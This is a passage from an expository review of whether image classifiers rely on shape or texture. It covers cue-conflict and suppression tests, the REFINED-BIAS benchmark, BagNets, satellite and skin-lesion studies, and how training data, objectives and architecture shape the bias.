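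With two cues weakened at once, ResNet-50 did best when only shape was left intact, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. The order of importance was different for networks trained on other kinds of images: those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture.

### Testing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues kept the idea of a shape-bias score but replaced the images and the formula. Their test, REFINED-BIAS, puts shape and texture in separate images, which avoids the errors a program could make when blending them. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) had also measured the two cues separately.

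The 6,000 photographs come from 20 groups of ImageNet classes, with 300 per group. Ten groups are things people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten are things people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, brain coral and dishcloths. To make a shape picture, a program cuts the object out of its background, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts squares of four sizes from inside the object, so that none contains the outline, and rearranges them to avoid a visible grid. People then checked the results and removed the bad ones.

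The scoring uses the network's whole ranking of classes. For picture *i*, let *r*ᵢ be the position of the correct class in that ranking. A first place counts as 1, a second place as 1/2 and a hundredth place as 1/100. The sensitivity to shape is the average over the *N* shape pictures, and the sensitivity to texture is the same average over the texture pictures:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ

The preference for shape then follows from the two sensitivities:

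shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

The preference is still a ratio, but the two sensitivities show how well a network recognises each cue.

People found the new pictures much clearer. Kim and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For textures, kappa was 0.29 on the old cue-conflict images and 0.80 on the new pictures. For shapes, it rose from 0.73 to 0.98. The comparison somewhat favors the new set, because raters of the old images had to name two things in one picture and the researchers had picked the new texture classes for their distinctive surfaces. But a kappa of 0.29 is low even without the comparison, and it is consistent with the 42% of textures that people got right.

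The researchers then tested 32 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they had been trained. One had basic training. The others added blended or partly erased photographs (eight networks), distorted textures (five), stylised or similar images meant to teach shape (three), training without labels that pulls together altered versions of a picture (three), or adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the network (12). Three of them show why the old score can mislead:

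| ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Old shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Trained on blended photographs | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Adversarial training with large changes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The network trained on blended photographs recognised both shape and texture better than the baseline network, but its cue-conflict score barely changed. The adversarially trained network's score more than tripled, even though it recognised both cues worse than the baseline. A researcher who looked only at this score would wrongly conclude that the adversarially trained network was the one that had learned about shape.

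The basic ResNet-50 is close to evenly balanced between shape and texture on the new test, whereas its texture share was about 78% on the old one. Kim and colleagues take this as agreement with Burgert and colleagues. But the balance depends on the classes, because the shape pictures and the texture pictures show different things. An outline of an hourglass may be easier or harder to recognize than a patch of strawberry, so a ratio near one half reflects the difficulty of the pictures as well as any property of the network.

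The old images had also given contradictory results about whether shape bias or texture bias goes with higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The more texture-biased networks were more accurate when only training varied, but the more shape-biased ones were more accurate when only architecture varied. On the new test, a stronger preference for shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the 32 ResNet-50s, higher sensitivity to each cue also went with higher accuracy, which suggests that the best networks use shape and texture together.

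The transformers Swin and CMT, which combine local detail into larger patterns step by step, were more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT. The old test showed little or no such difference. Among convolutional networks, those with wider receptive fields were more sensitive to shape. Brendel and Bethge's network with 33-pixel receptive fields scored 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture, so the ordinary ResNet-50 gets a good deal more from contours than a network confined to small patches.

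Kim and colleagues defend their test by showing that it gives the expected results. Four kinds of training that should encourage the use of shape raised the shape preference, and adversarial training, which they did not expect to change it, did not. This check is reasonable but partly circular, because nobody knows independently how adversarial training affects a network's use of shape. The result also depends on careful selection of classes. When the researchers included classes with no distinctive shape or surface, none of the four kinds of training raised the shape preference significantly, and adversarial training changed it significantly. They also describe removing every trace of shape from a texture image as an open problem.

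### Preference and reliance

Cue conflict measures preference and suppression measures reliance, so the two methods can give different answers about the same network without either being wrong.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for the right class, and in an ordinary photograph texture contributes 3 points and shape contributes 2. In a cue-conflict image, the texture class wins by 3 to 2. A filter that removes half of the texture from the photograph leaves 3.5 points, while a shuffle that separately removes all of the shape leaves 3. Accuracy falls further when shape is removed, so the network appears to rely more on shape in a suppression test, although texture carries more weight.

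The discrepancy in this example arises only because the filter removes less than the shuffle does. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in practice, writing that suppression "only reduces rather than eliminates features". By their measures, the bilateral filter leaves half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They wanted a common scale for the damage that different transformations do. Similarity to the original picture is a bad one, since moving a picture sideways by five pixels ruins the match between edges and leaves the object as recognisable as before. They asked instead how well the 16 categories can still be told apart. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed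 features and found the combinations of features that best separate the categories in unaltered pictures. In that space, they computed the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, a ratio *J*. The damage done by a transformation is

SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(unaltered)

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before and rises as they become less distinct.

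They used Gaussian blur to remove texture and grid distortion, which warps the picture, to remove shape. They applied each at many strengths and compared accuracy at equal SDI. All five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

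The matching is sensible, but it may not be what reversed the result, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the transformations. They replaced the patch shuffle, which makes false edges, with a smooth warp, and they used Gaussian blur where the main 2025 experiment had used the edge-preserving filter. In a pilot with fixed settings and no matching, ResNet-50 already kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, and four of the five networks did worse under blur. Blur also weakens contours, so some of the accuracy loss they attribute to missing texture may come from weaker local shape. They limit their conclusion to these transformations, networks and reference features.

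In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) replies more generally to Burgert and colleagues. He argues that a network that performs worse when shape is removed is sensitive to shape, but that shape need not dominate when it competes with texture. In his small experiment with textured squares and circles, texture dominated in both kinds of test.

A network's preference between cues can also change without a matching change in what it relies on. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the standard way to raise the shape-bias score. Shuffling or rotating patches of the test images reduced its accuracy at about the same rate as that of a network with ordinary training. It had learned to choose shape over texture when the two conflict, without becoming noticeably more dependent on the arrangement of the whole object.

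### Are the networks "not biased towards texture"?

The title of the paper by Burgert and colleagues contradicts the title of the 2018 paper almost word for word, but the two are about different things. The 2018 title is about which cue wins when cues conflict. The 2025 experiment has no cue conflicts, so it can't show that texture doesn't win them. The strongest evidence against texture winning these conflicts comes from the white backgrounds, which raised the same ResNet-50's score from 21% to 66%.

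The 2025 results bear more directly on the other 2018 conclusion, that machine recognition relies too much on texture, and they weaken it somewhat. A network that depended mainly on texture shouldn't keep 80% of its accuracy once half of the texture is gone. One that used only fine surface patterns should keep most of its accuracy when the image is cut into squares about 37 pixels wide and shuffled, but ResNet-50 kept 28%. Even if much of that loss comes from the grid lines, the network is clearly using contours or patterns that extend beyond a single square.

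But ResNet-50 did not use the whole object as people do, either. It lost about as much accuracy when global shape was removed (17%) as when texture was removed (20%). It relied mainly on the structure in between, which Burgert and colleagues call local shape and which people could do without far more easily. Without texture, ResNet-50 lost about ten times as much accuracy as people did. That ratio is unstable because people lost only 2%, but the difference would be surprising if the network had no particular dependence on texture.

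Shuffling may also destroy more than shape. Shuffling an image in 37-pixel squares breaks up any larger pattern, including a leopard's larger rosettes in a close-up or a row of bottles, and the 2018 paper counted a picture of many bottles as a texture. The measures that found the texture fully intact could not detect this damage. One covers variation within windows 11 pixels wide and the other covers only fine detail. Both are capped at 100%, so they can't register the extra edges that the shuffle adds. Some of what the 2018 experiment counted as texture is therefore what the 2025 experiment counts as local shape. Burgert and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that the texture answers in the original experiment may have reflected local shape.

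Burgert and colleagues claim less in their abstract than in their title, saying only that the networks are "not inherently texture-biased". The evidence for "inherently", from two versions of ResNet-50, is stronger than the evidence for the rest of the claim, from the comparison with people. With the same architecture and photographs, changing the training recipe raised the accuracy kept without local shape from 28% to 62%, and the accuracy kept without texture from 80% to 87%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, because the modern recipe pastes and erases parts of pictures, which resembles the shuffling test. They list this as a limitation.

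## How much does texture reveal about an object's class?

Surface detail predicts ImageNet's labels well. A network that sees a photograph only as separate squares 33 pixels wide, and ignores where each square came from, ranks the right class among its top five for 87.6% of test photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The squares also contain local shape, so texture can't account for all of this accuracy, but it is clearly a useful cue for a network trained on these photographs.

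### Classifying from small patches

That network is a BagNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, named it after the "bag of words", a way of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. Before deep learning, image classifiers that counted local features in the same way had reached a top-5 accuracy of up to 75% on ImageNet. (Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures whose correct class is among the five the network ranks highest.)

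To make a BagNet, Brendel and Bethge took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter sees a single position, so it doesn't widen the receptive field. They built versions whose units see patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. The network describes each patch with 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier (a weighted sum for each class) turns these into 1,000 class scores. The score of class *c* for the whole picture is the average over its *P* patches:

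*s*_c = (1/*P*) Σₚ *w*_c · *f*(*x*ₚ)

Here *f*(*x*ₚ) is the description of patch *p* and *w*_c holds the weights for class *c*. Because the formula only averages, swapping two patches doesn't change the result. The scores also add up, so five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as that of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. With 33-pixel patches, BagNet reached 87.6%.

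Because the network scores each patch separately, Brendel and Bethge could look up which patches gave the most evidence for a class. For flamingos these mostly showed beaks, and for book jackets they mostly showed lettering. The network recognised grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence was often human fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up like a trophy for photographs. Many of the other patches show local shape.

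Ordinary networks behave partly like BagNets. VGG-16 scored 90.1% on photographs and still scored 79.4% on versions scrambled by a texture-synthesis program, which people found much harder to recognize. When Brendel and Bethge masked several parts of a picture that were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16's score was close to the sum of the effects of masking each part alone. The parts interacted more in deeper networks, and the scrambling method doesn't work on ResNets, so the resemblance to BagNets is strongest for VGG-16.

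### A classifier on texture statistics

Gatys and colleagues found something similar in 2015 without restricting the receptive field. They computed Gram matrices, tables of texture statistics that discard position, for every ImageNet training picture at several layers of VGG-19. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's table to predict the object's class, and accuracy improved from layer to layer. At the last pooling layer, the classifier reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, against 88.6% for the full network on the same pictures.

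They thought this was unsurprising, because an object's class doesn't depend on where it is in the photograph, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. A classifier should therefore be able to read out the class without position information.

The last layer's table may describe more than texture. A unit that deep in VGG-19 has a receptive field wider than the picture, so it could respond to a whole cat, and the table would still indicate a cat after its responses were added up over all positions. Gatys and colleagues noticed a version of this. When they synthesised textures from a photograph of an ordinary scene, each patch kept its own layout, and the patches grew larger as they matched more layers. Their texture model also stopped one pooling layer earlier, since higher layers didn't improve the textures. The 87.7% shows that the network needs little information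 about position once its filters have been applied. BagNets are better evidence about texture, because no unit in them has a receptive field that covers the whole animal.

### The same patches on Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to check whether texture still predicted an image's class in their painted copy of ImageNet. They trained and tested the same architectures on both datasets. The scores are top-5 accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 0.5%.

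| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 16.4 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 | 4.2 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 | 2.5 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 |

A 9-pixel patch covers about 4% of the image's width, enough to show a bit of fur, a colour or a single edge, but hardly any object parts. Averaging the evidence from such patches still gives 70.0% accuracy on ImageNet, only 23 points below ResNet-50. This is probably the clearest evidence that fine surface detail, including colour, predicts ImageNet's classes.

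On Stylized-ImageNet, where the painted surfaces are unrelated to the class, the gap between the two networks is 69 points. Geirhos and colleagues took the table as a clear sign that the new dataset removes local texture cues and forces a network to integrate information over long distances. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong, since a BagNet with 33-pixel patches can't integrate information over long distances and still scored 48.9%. Stylising a photograph preserves many of its contours, and a 33-pixel patch can contain an ear.

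### Texture without the outline

A more direct test of what texture reveals is to show it in isolation. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, using three small sets of ImageNet classes that they had picked by intuition. They expected shape to distinguish the classes in the first set (12 classes), texture those in the second (14) and colour those in the third (17).

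Ge and colleagues used a program to separate each object from its background. For the texture picture, the program converted the object to grey, took four square patches at least 99% inside the object and put them side by side. For the shape picture, it kept the silhouette and an estimate of each point's distance from the camera. The researchers trained a separate ResNet-18 on each kind of picture and showed the same kinds of picture to 109 people, who also saw two example photographs of every class. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

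| Classes chosen for | Network, texture only | Network, shape only | People, texture only | People, shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 84 | 90 | 49.0 | 90.0 |
| Texture | 81 | 64 | 40.0 | 33.1 |
| Colour | 73 | 70 | 19.7 | 32.3 |

Given four grey patches, the network got 84% right even on the classes chosen for their shape. People got about half as many right from the same patches. The comparison favours the network, which had trained on hundreds of texture pictures per class, while the participants had seen two ordinary photographs. But it shows that the patches held a good deal of information that people without practice didn't pick up.

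Which cue matters most also depends on what the classifier has to tell apart. In an example from Ge and colleagues, stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse, while shape distinguishes it from a car painted with zebra stripes.

### Weighing texture against shape

If texture is this informative, "elephant" might be a sensible answer to the cat with elephant skin. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose someone has to decide between cat and elephant, and the two are equally common. Wrinkled grey skin like that in the picture is 50 times as common in photographs of elephants as in photographs of cats. The outline is 10 times as common in photographs of cats. If the two cues are independent, Bayes' rule says to multiply the ratios:

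odds of elephant to cat = 1 × 50 × (1/10) = 5

The reasoner answers "elephant" at 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Without the outline, the odds would have been 50 to 1, so the outline did count. An answer that follows the texture therefore doesn't prove that a classifier has ignored the shape. Had the outline favoured cat by 100 to 1, the same reasoner would have answered "cat" at 2 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition (3.9 − 2.3 = 1.6), and the last step of a BagNet also adds up evidence.

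One of the calculation's three assumptions is that cats and elephants are equally common, which is roughly true of ImageNet's classes and easy to correct for elsewhere.

Another assumption is that the cues are independent within each class: among elephant photographs, seeing the skin shouldn't change how likely the outline is. In real photographs it does, because a close-up shows wrinkles but no outline, and a distant shot shows the reverse. The assumption fails badly when a classifier treats several patches of the same skin as separate evidence. Two such patches would give odds of 2,500 to 1, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. In a cue-conflict picture the skin covers the whole frame, so a classifier can repeat this error over many patches.

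The last assumption, that ratios learned from photographs apply to this picture, fails for an image unlike any photograph. Grey wrinkled skin is strong evidence for an elephant because real cats never have it, but that reason disappears once a program can put any surface on any shape. For a viewer who knows this and takes the shape to be the object pictured, the skin's ratio falls to 1 to 1, the outline's stays at 10 to 1, and the answer is "cat". Perhaps people do something like this, since they have seen plenty of statues and stuffed toys, but a network trained only on photographs has had no chance to learn it.

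ResNet-50 favored elephant over cat by much more than 5 to 1. Its top three guesses for the picture were Indian elephant, indri (a lemur) and black swan, which together took 99.9% of the probability. That left about 0.1% for all the cat classes combined, so elephant was ahead of cat by hundreds to one. The network may have given the outline very little weight, or it may have counted the skin many times over. One picture isn't enough to determine which, but either way it's hard to defend the result as a careful weighing of two good cues.

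### Satellite and medical images

People expect a classifier to rely on shape for everyday objects, but few would expect that of one that labels farmland in aerial photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five satellite and aerial datasets and five medical ones, then weakened one cue at a time, as they had done with ImageNet photographs. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 is chance level and 1 is the score on unaltered images.

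On all five satellite datasets, accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers smoothed the texture away. The drop was larger than for networks trained on everyday photographs, while shuffling patches reduced accuracy less. Removing colour also lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that many of these classes, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by repeated patterns and have no distinct outline. When they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, the loss from weakening texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, and the loss from weakening shape grew by up to 7%.

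The medical networks depended most on colour, which makes sense for stained tissue and blood cells. The exception was chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Smoothing the texture lowered accuracy moderately for tissue slides and blood cells and very little for retina and skin images. The retina and skin results deserve less weight, though, because those two networks got only 44% and 54% of the unaltered pictures right, averaged over classes, and may never have learned the fine detail that the filter removed.

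Burgert and colleagues had also checked their transformations only on ImageNet photographs. The smoothing filter may remove more texture from aerial photographs of crops, which would exaggerate the satellite networks' dependence on texture. The direction of the result is still plausible. Even within ImageNet, they found that networks relied unusually heavily on texture for some classes, including bath towel, stingray, American alligator and a kind of mushroom.

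### Skin lesions

Doctors look for melanoma in pictures of moles and other skin lesions taken through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope. In *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) asked whether it makes sense to encourage a network to use shape when classifying such pictures. They used two collections, ISIC, with more than 20,000 training images, and D7P, with about 1,000 images in total. Each had one version with several diagnoses and another with only melanoma and ordinary moles.

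Lucieri and colleagues first trained separate ResNet-50s on pictures that kept a single cue. Scrambling all the pixels left only colour, a mask of the lesion left only shape, and shuffled patches of a sketch-like version left only texture. Colour alone gave the best results on both ISIC and D7P, followed by texture on ISIC and shape on D7P. They suspect this difference arises because ISIC is larger, which gives a network more chance to learn fine patterns. Removing colour but keeping the other two cues did less harm than colour's first place would suggest, so texture and shape together seem to make up for much of its loss.

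Lucieri and colleagues next used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). Phase carries most of the information about edges and outlines, and amplitude carries much of the colour. They trained networks on pictures whose phases or amplitudes they had replaced with those of random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent. Imagenette is an easy subset of ImageNet.

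| Dataset | Unaltered | Amplitude kept | Phase kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 97.8 | 50.3 | 92.0 |
| ISIC, all diagnoses | 85.9 | 52.9 | 69.3 |
| ISIC, melanoma or mole | 88.5 | 78.4 | 80.8 |
| D7P, melanoma or mole | 82.0 | 69.7 | 67.7 |

For everyday objects, Fourier phase alone was nearly enough to identify the class. For skin lesions, removing either phase or amplitude reduced performance by a similar amount when the task was to distinguish melanoma from moles.

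They then tried to improve the classifiers by giving each training picture the amplitudes of another picture while keeping its label, which pushes a network towards phase and so towards shape. On the skin datasets this lowered accuracy in three of four cases and left it about the same in the fourth. They also tried the reverse, keeping a picture's own amplitudes and borrowing phases. That raised accuracy on ISIC's melanoma-or-mole task from 88.5% to 89.2%, the only statistically significant gain, and lowered it on both tasks with more diagnoses.

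Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the usual case for shape bias doesn't apply to dermoscopy, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The shape-oriented training also lowered accuracy slightly on Imagenette, so the drop isn't specific to skin images. Such training is meant to help on unfamiliar kinds of image, and they tested only on images like the training ones. Their finding that diagnosis draws on several cues is better supported, and a later study's results are consistent with it. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, combined four public datasets, totalling 20,411 records, with labels for 48 visual signs that dermatologists use. Classifiers that had only the shape signs or only the colour signs diagnosed less accurately than those with a mixture.

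### When networks use too little texture

In some tasks, the problem is the opposite of texture bias. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies four tasks in which the answer depends on fine patterns across the whole image and overall shape means little: identifying types of tissue in microscope slides, kinds of fabric, kinds of ground, and whether an image is real or AI-generated.

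They also split images into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are slow changes across the image, such as one side being darker than the other, and high frequencies are fine detail like the weave of a cloth. To find out which frequencies a trained ResNet-50 used, they removed one narrow band at a time from the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. A few of the lowest bands accounted for most of the drop, with the very lowest contributing 24% for tissue and 28% for ground types.

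They then removed the lowest frequency bands from the training pictures as well and trained new networks from scratch. The new networks performed better, by up to 10%, even though the removed bands held the information the original networks had used most. On tissue slides, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. The new networks spread their reliance over higher frequencies, which were evidently better evidence. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%.

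Şirin and colleagues describe the low frequencies as background features, such as shading and camera effects, that a network learns first because they are simple. They call this reliance a shortcut, using the term more broadly than the 2020 definition to include rules that do poorly even on i.i.d. tests. The reliance also did harm in other settings. Adding artificial fog cut accuracy drastically, and training without the lowest frequency bands recovered up to 40%.

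The accuracy gain is solid, as it appeared with several network designs and on separate test images, but the explanation is less certain. After removing the low-frequency bands, the researchers rescaled each dataset to a standard average and spread. With the large, slow variations gone, rescaling amplified the fine detail, and that alone may make it easier to learn. Frequency is also an imperfect stand-in for texture, because sharp outlines contain high frequencies too.

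Size and specialised training helped. Hibou-L, a network with 300 million weights trained on tissue images, reached 90% without pruning, and removing the first few low bands made no difference. The pruned ResNet-50 came within two points of Hibou-L with less than a tenth of the weights.

Low frequencies were sometimes useful. The researchers ran the same test on photographs of galaxies and satellite images of land use, two tasks that mix texture with shape. Removing the lowest frequency bands lowered accuracy by about 1% on ordinary test images but still raised it by 3% to 7% on corrupted ones.

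## Why do ImageNet-trained networks prefer texture?

Texture predicts ImageNet's labels well, but global shape predicts many of them too, so texture's usefulness doesn't explain why networks favour it. The preference could come from the data, including how the photographs are cropped and altered during training, from the training objective, or from the architecture. Hermann and colleagues varied all three and found that the data mattered most. Altering the training photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, while replacing its convolutions with a different operation changed it by three points. Kayyam argues that the architecture is the root of the problem and that more data won't solve it.

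### Learning shape when the labels require it

If convolutional networks could hardly learn shape, they would rely on texture regardless of their training data. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes. They trained some copies to classify the images by shape and others by texture, using between 5% and 100% of the training images.

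One set of images was the cue-conflict pictures. Another used figures that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s, in which small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of little S's. The last was photographs with artificial corruptions such as fog or motion blur, with the type of corruption counted as the texture.

The letters allow the fairest comparison because the large and small letters have the same 26 forms and differ only in size, and a perfect learner could get every answer right in either task. Nobody knows how much shape or texture remains in the other two sets. To check whether the networks had learned the large letters in general, the researchers tested them on large letters built from small letters absent from training.

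Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training to do so. A BagNet limited to 17-pixel patches did better on the small letters, which suggests that naming the large ones requires relating distant parts of the image.

Hermann and colleagues concluded that texture bias seems to come from training on ImageNet rather than from the networks' inductive bias, meaning the factors other than the data that make a learner favour one solution over another that fits equally well. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that convolutional networks can learn global shape, because the labels left each network with only one useful cue. It doesn't show which cue the networks learn when shape and texture both predict the label, as they do in most photographs.

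### Cropping and altering the photographs

Standard ImageNet training rarely uses a whole photograph. On each pass, the training program crops a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. A square crop covering 8% of a square photograph is about 28% as wide as the photograph. One pass may show the network an elephant's flank and the next its ear, both labelled "elephant". Many of these crops contain wrinkled skin, but few contain the animal's whole outline.

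Hermann and colleagues trained four networks twice, once with random crops and once with centre crops of each photograph. The figures in the table are percentages. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the network ranks the right class first.

| Network | Shape bias, centre crops | Shape bias, random crops | Top-1 accuracy, centre crops | Top-1 accuracy, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
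| AlexNet | 37.5 | 28.2 | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| VGG-16 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 62.5 | 71.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.4 | 19.5 | 70.7 | 76.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 27.9 | 23.1 | 77.3 | 80.3 |

Training on random crops instead of centre crops lowered the shape bias of all four networks by five to nine points and raised their accuracy by three to nine points. Engineers use random crops for the accuracy, which probably improves because each photograph yields many different training examples. But all four networks still preferred texture when trained on centre crops, so random cropping explains only part of the bias.

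The researchers then changed how the photographs looked. Most ImageNet photographs show well-lit scenes, while people also see objects in poor light and at a distance. Adding random noise to half of the training images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%. Distorting the colours raised it to 25.8%, and blurring raised it to 25.2%. Rotating the images by quarter turns left it almost unchanged, at 19.4%.

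The gains added up when they combined the changes. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above, and the last three columns give top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs, hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes, and Stylized-ImageNet.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Photographs | Sketches | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
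| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 9.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| + changes to 75% of images, not 50% | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
| + 270 passes through the data, not 90 | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 |

The higher score reflects more shape answers, not just fewer texture answers. The first network named either the shape or the texture class for 60.1% of the cue-conflict pictures and the last for 61.6%, while the share of shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3%. The first three changes nearly doubled the shape bias and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The other three lowered it by almost five more. The last two also did not improve accuracy on sketches, so the highest scores in the table don't mean that the network got better at recognising shapes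 in general.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, got much further with the same architecture by altering the training images to imitate the development of human sight. Infants see less sharply than adults, with less contrast and colour, so the researchers blurred and faded the early training images, then gradually returned them to normal over a training run that represented 25 years of life.

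They trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34%, and the strongest version of the new training gave 90%. A milder version gave 70% and also raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. The shape bias also rose with ImageNet photographs and in eight other architectures. When the researchers tested the three changes separately, contrast had by far the largest effect. Changing only contrast gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for changing only sharpness. Showing the stages in random order raised the shape bias less than showing them in order.

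These results strongly suggest that the training images can determine which cue a network prefers. They don't show that ordinary photographs alone create the texture preference, because noise or low contrast makes fine texture harder to use, and a network that would otherwise favour texture may be unable to rely on it.

### The training objective

ImageNet's labels might also push a network towards texture. Telling 120 dog breeds apart requires learning about fur, which a different task might not require. Hermann and colleagues tested this with self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled photographs by solving a task whose answers the training program can check automatically.

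In the rotation task, a network predicts whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The exemplar task trains a network to produce similar internal representations for altered copies of the same photograph. SimCLR does the same with a different loss and its own set of crops, colour changes and blur. BigBiGAN trains a network together with an image generator. After each kind of training, the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers to classify images using ImageNet's labels.

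| Training | Shape bias, AlexNet | Shape bias, ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 29.8 | 21.9 | 75.8 |
| Rotation | 47.0 | 32.3 | 44.4 |
| Exemplar | 29.9 | 14.4 | 41.8 |
| BigBiGAN | not tested | 31.9 | 55.4 |
| SimCLR | not tested | 37.0 | 69.2 |
| Labels, with SimCLR's alterations | not tested | 40.4 | 76.3 |

All of these networks preferred texture, including those whose convolutional layers were trained without class labels. Among the self-supervised AlexNets, the one trained to predict image rotation had the highest shape bias, perhaps because a texture that looks the same in every orientation gives no clue to how the image was rotated. But the rotation-trained ResNet-50 named the shape class only slightly more often than the one trained on labels (14.2% of images against 13.5%). Its higher shape bias came mostly from naming the texture class less often.

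SimCLR's higher shape bias seems to come from its data augmentation and not from its objective, since supervised training with the same augmentation produced an even higher shape bias. The supervised network trained this way had almost twice the shape bias of the standard ResNet-50 and slightly better accuracy, so a higher shape bias does not have to reduce accuracy.

Objectives that involve generating images may matter more. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) turned three image generators into classifiers and found shape biases of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, about the same as people's. But these systems also differ from ImageNet classifiers in architecture and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective.

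Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the architecture and data fixed. They used a network that can learn to classify pictures and to judge how probable a picture is, both at once. For a picture *x* with label *y*, the joint probability splits into two parts:

log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*)

Ordinary classifiers learn only the probability of the label given the picture. A second part of the training objective rewards the network for capturing what photographs look like, whether or not that helps with the label. The researchers trained 11 versions with different weights on the two parts. A mixture had the most human-like shape bias, ahead of both pure classification and pure generation.

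So the objective has an effect of its own, though part of the generators' advantage may have a simpler source. According to Chang Ortega and colleagues, other researchers had partly reproduced that advantage by blurring the input to an ordinary classifier. The ImageNet networks that Chang Ortega's team built also worked on images that another network had compressed, which may have removed some fine texture before training began. The compression was the same for all 11 versions, so it can't explain the differences between them.

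The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, also has an effect. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a range of learning rates and found that higher rates gave a higher shape bias. They suggest that large steps add randomness to training, much as noise adds randomness to the images.

### The architecture

Hermann and colleagues compared 16 networks with high accuracy on ImageNet, all trained with the same settings. The more accurate networks tended to have a higher shape bias, but all of them still preferred texture. Three networks designed to imitate the primate visual system, called CORnets, also preferred texture, with shape biases ranging from 14.9% to 36.7%.

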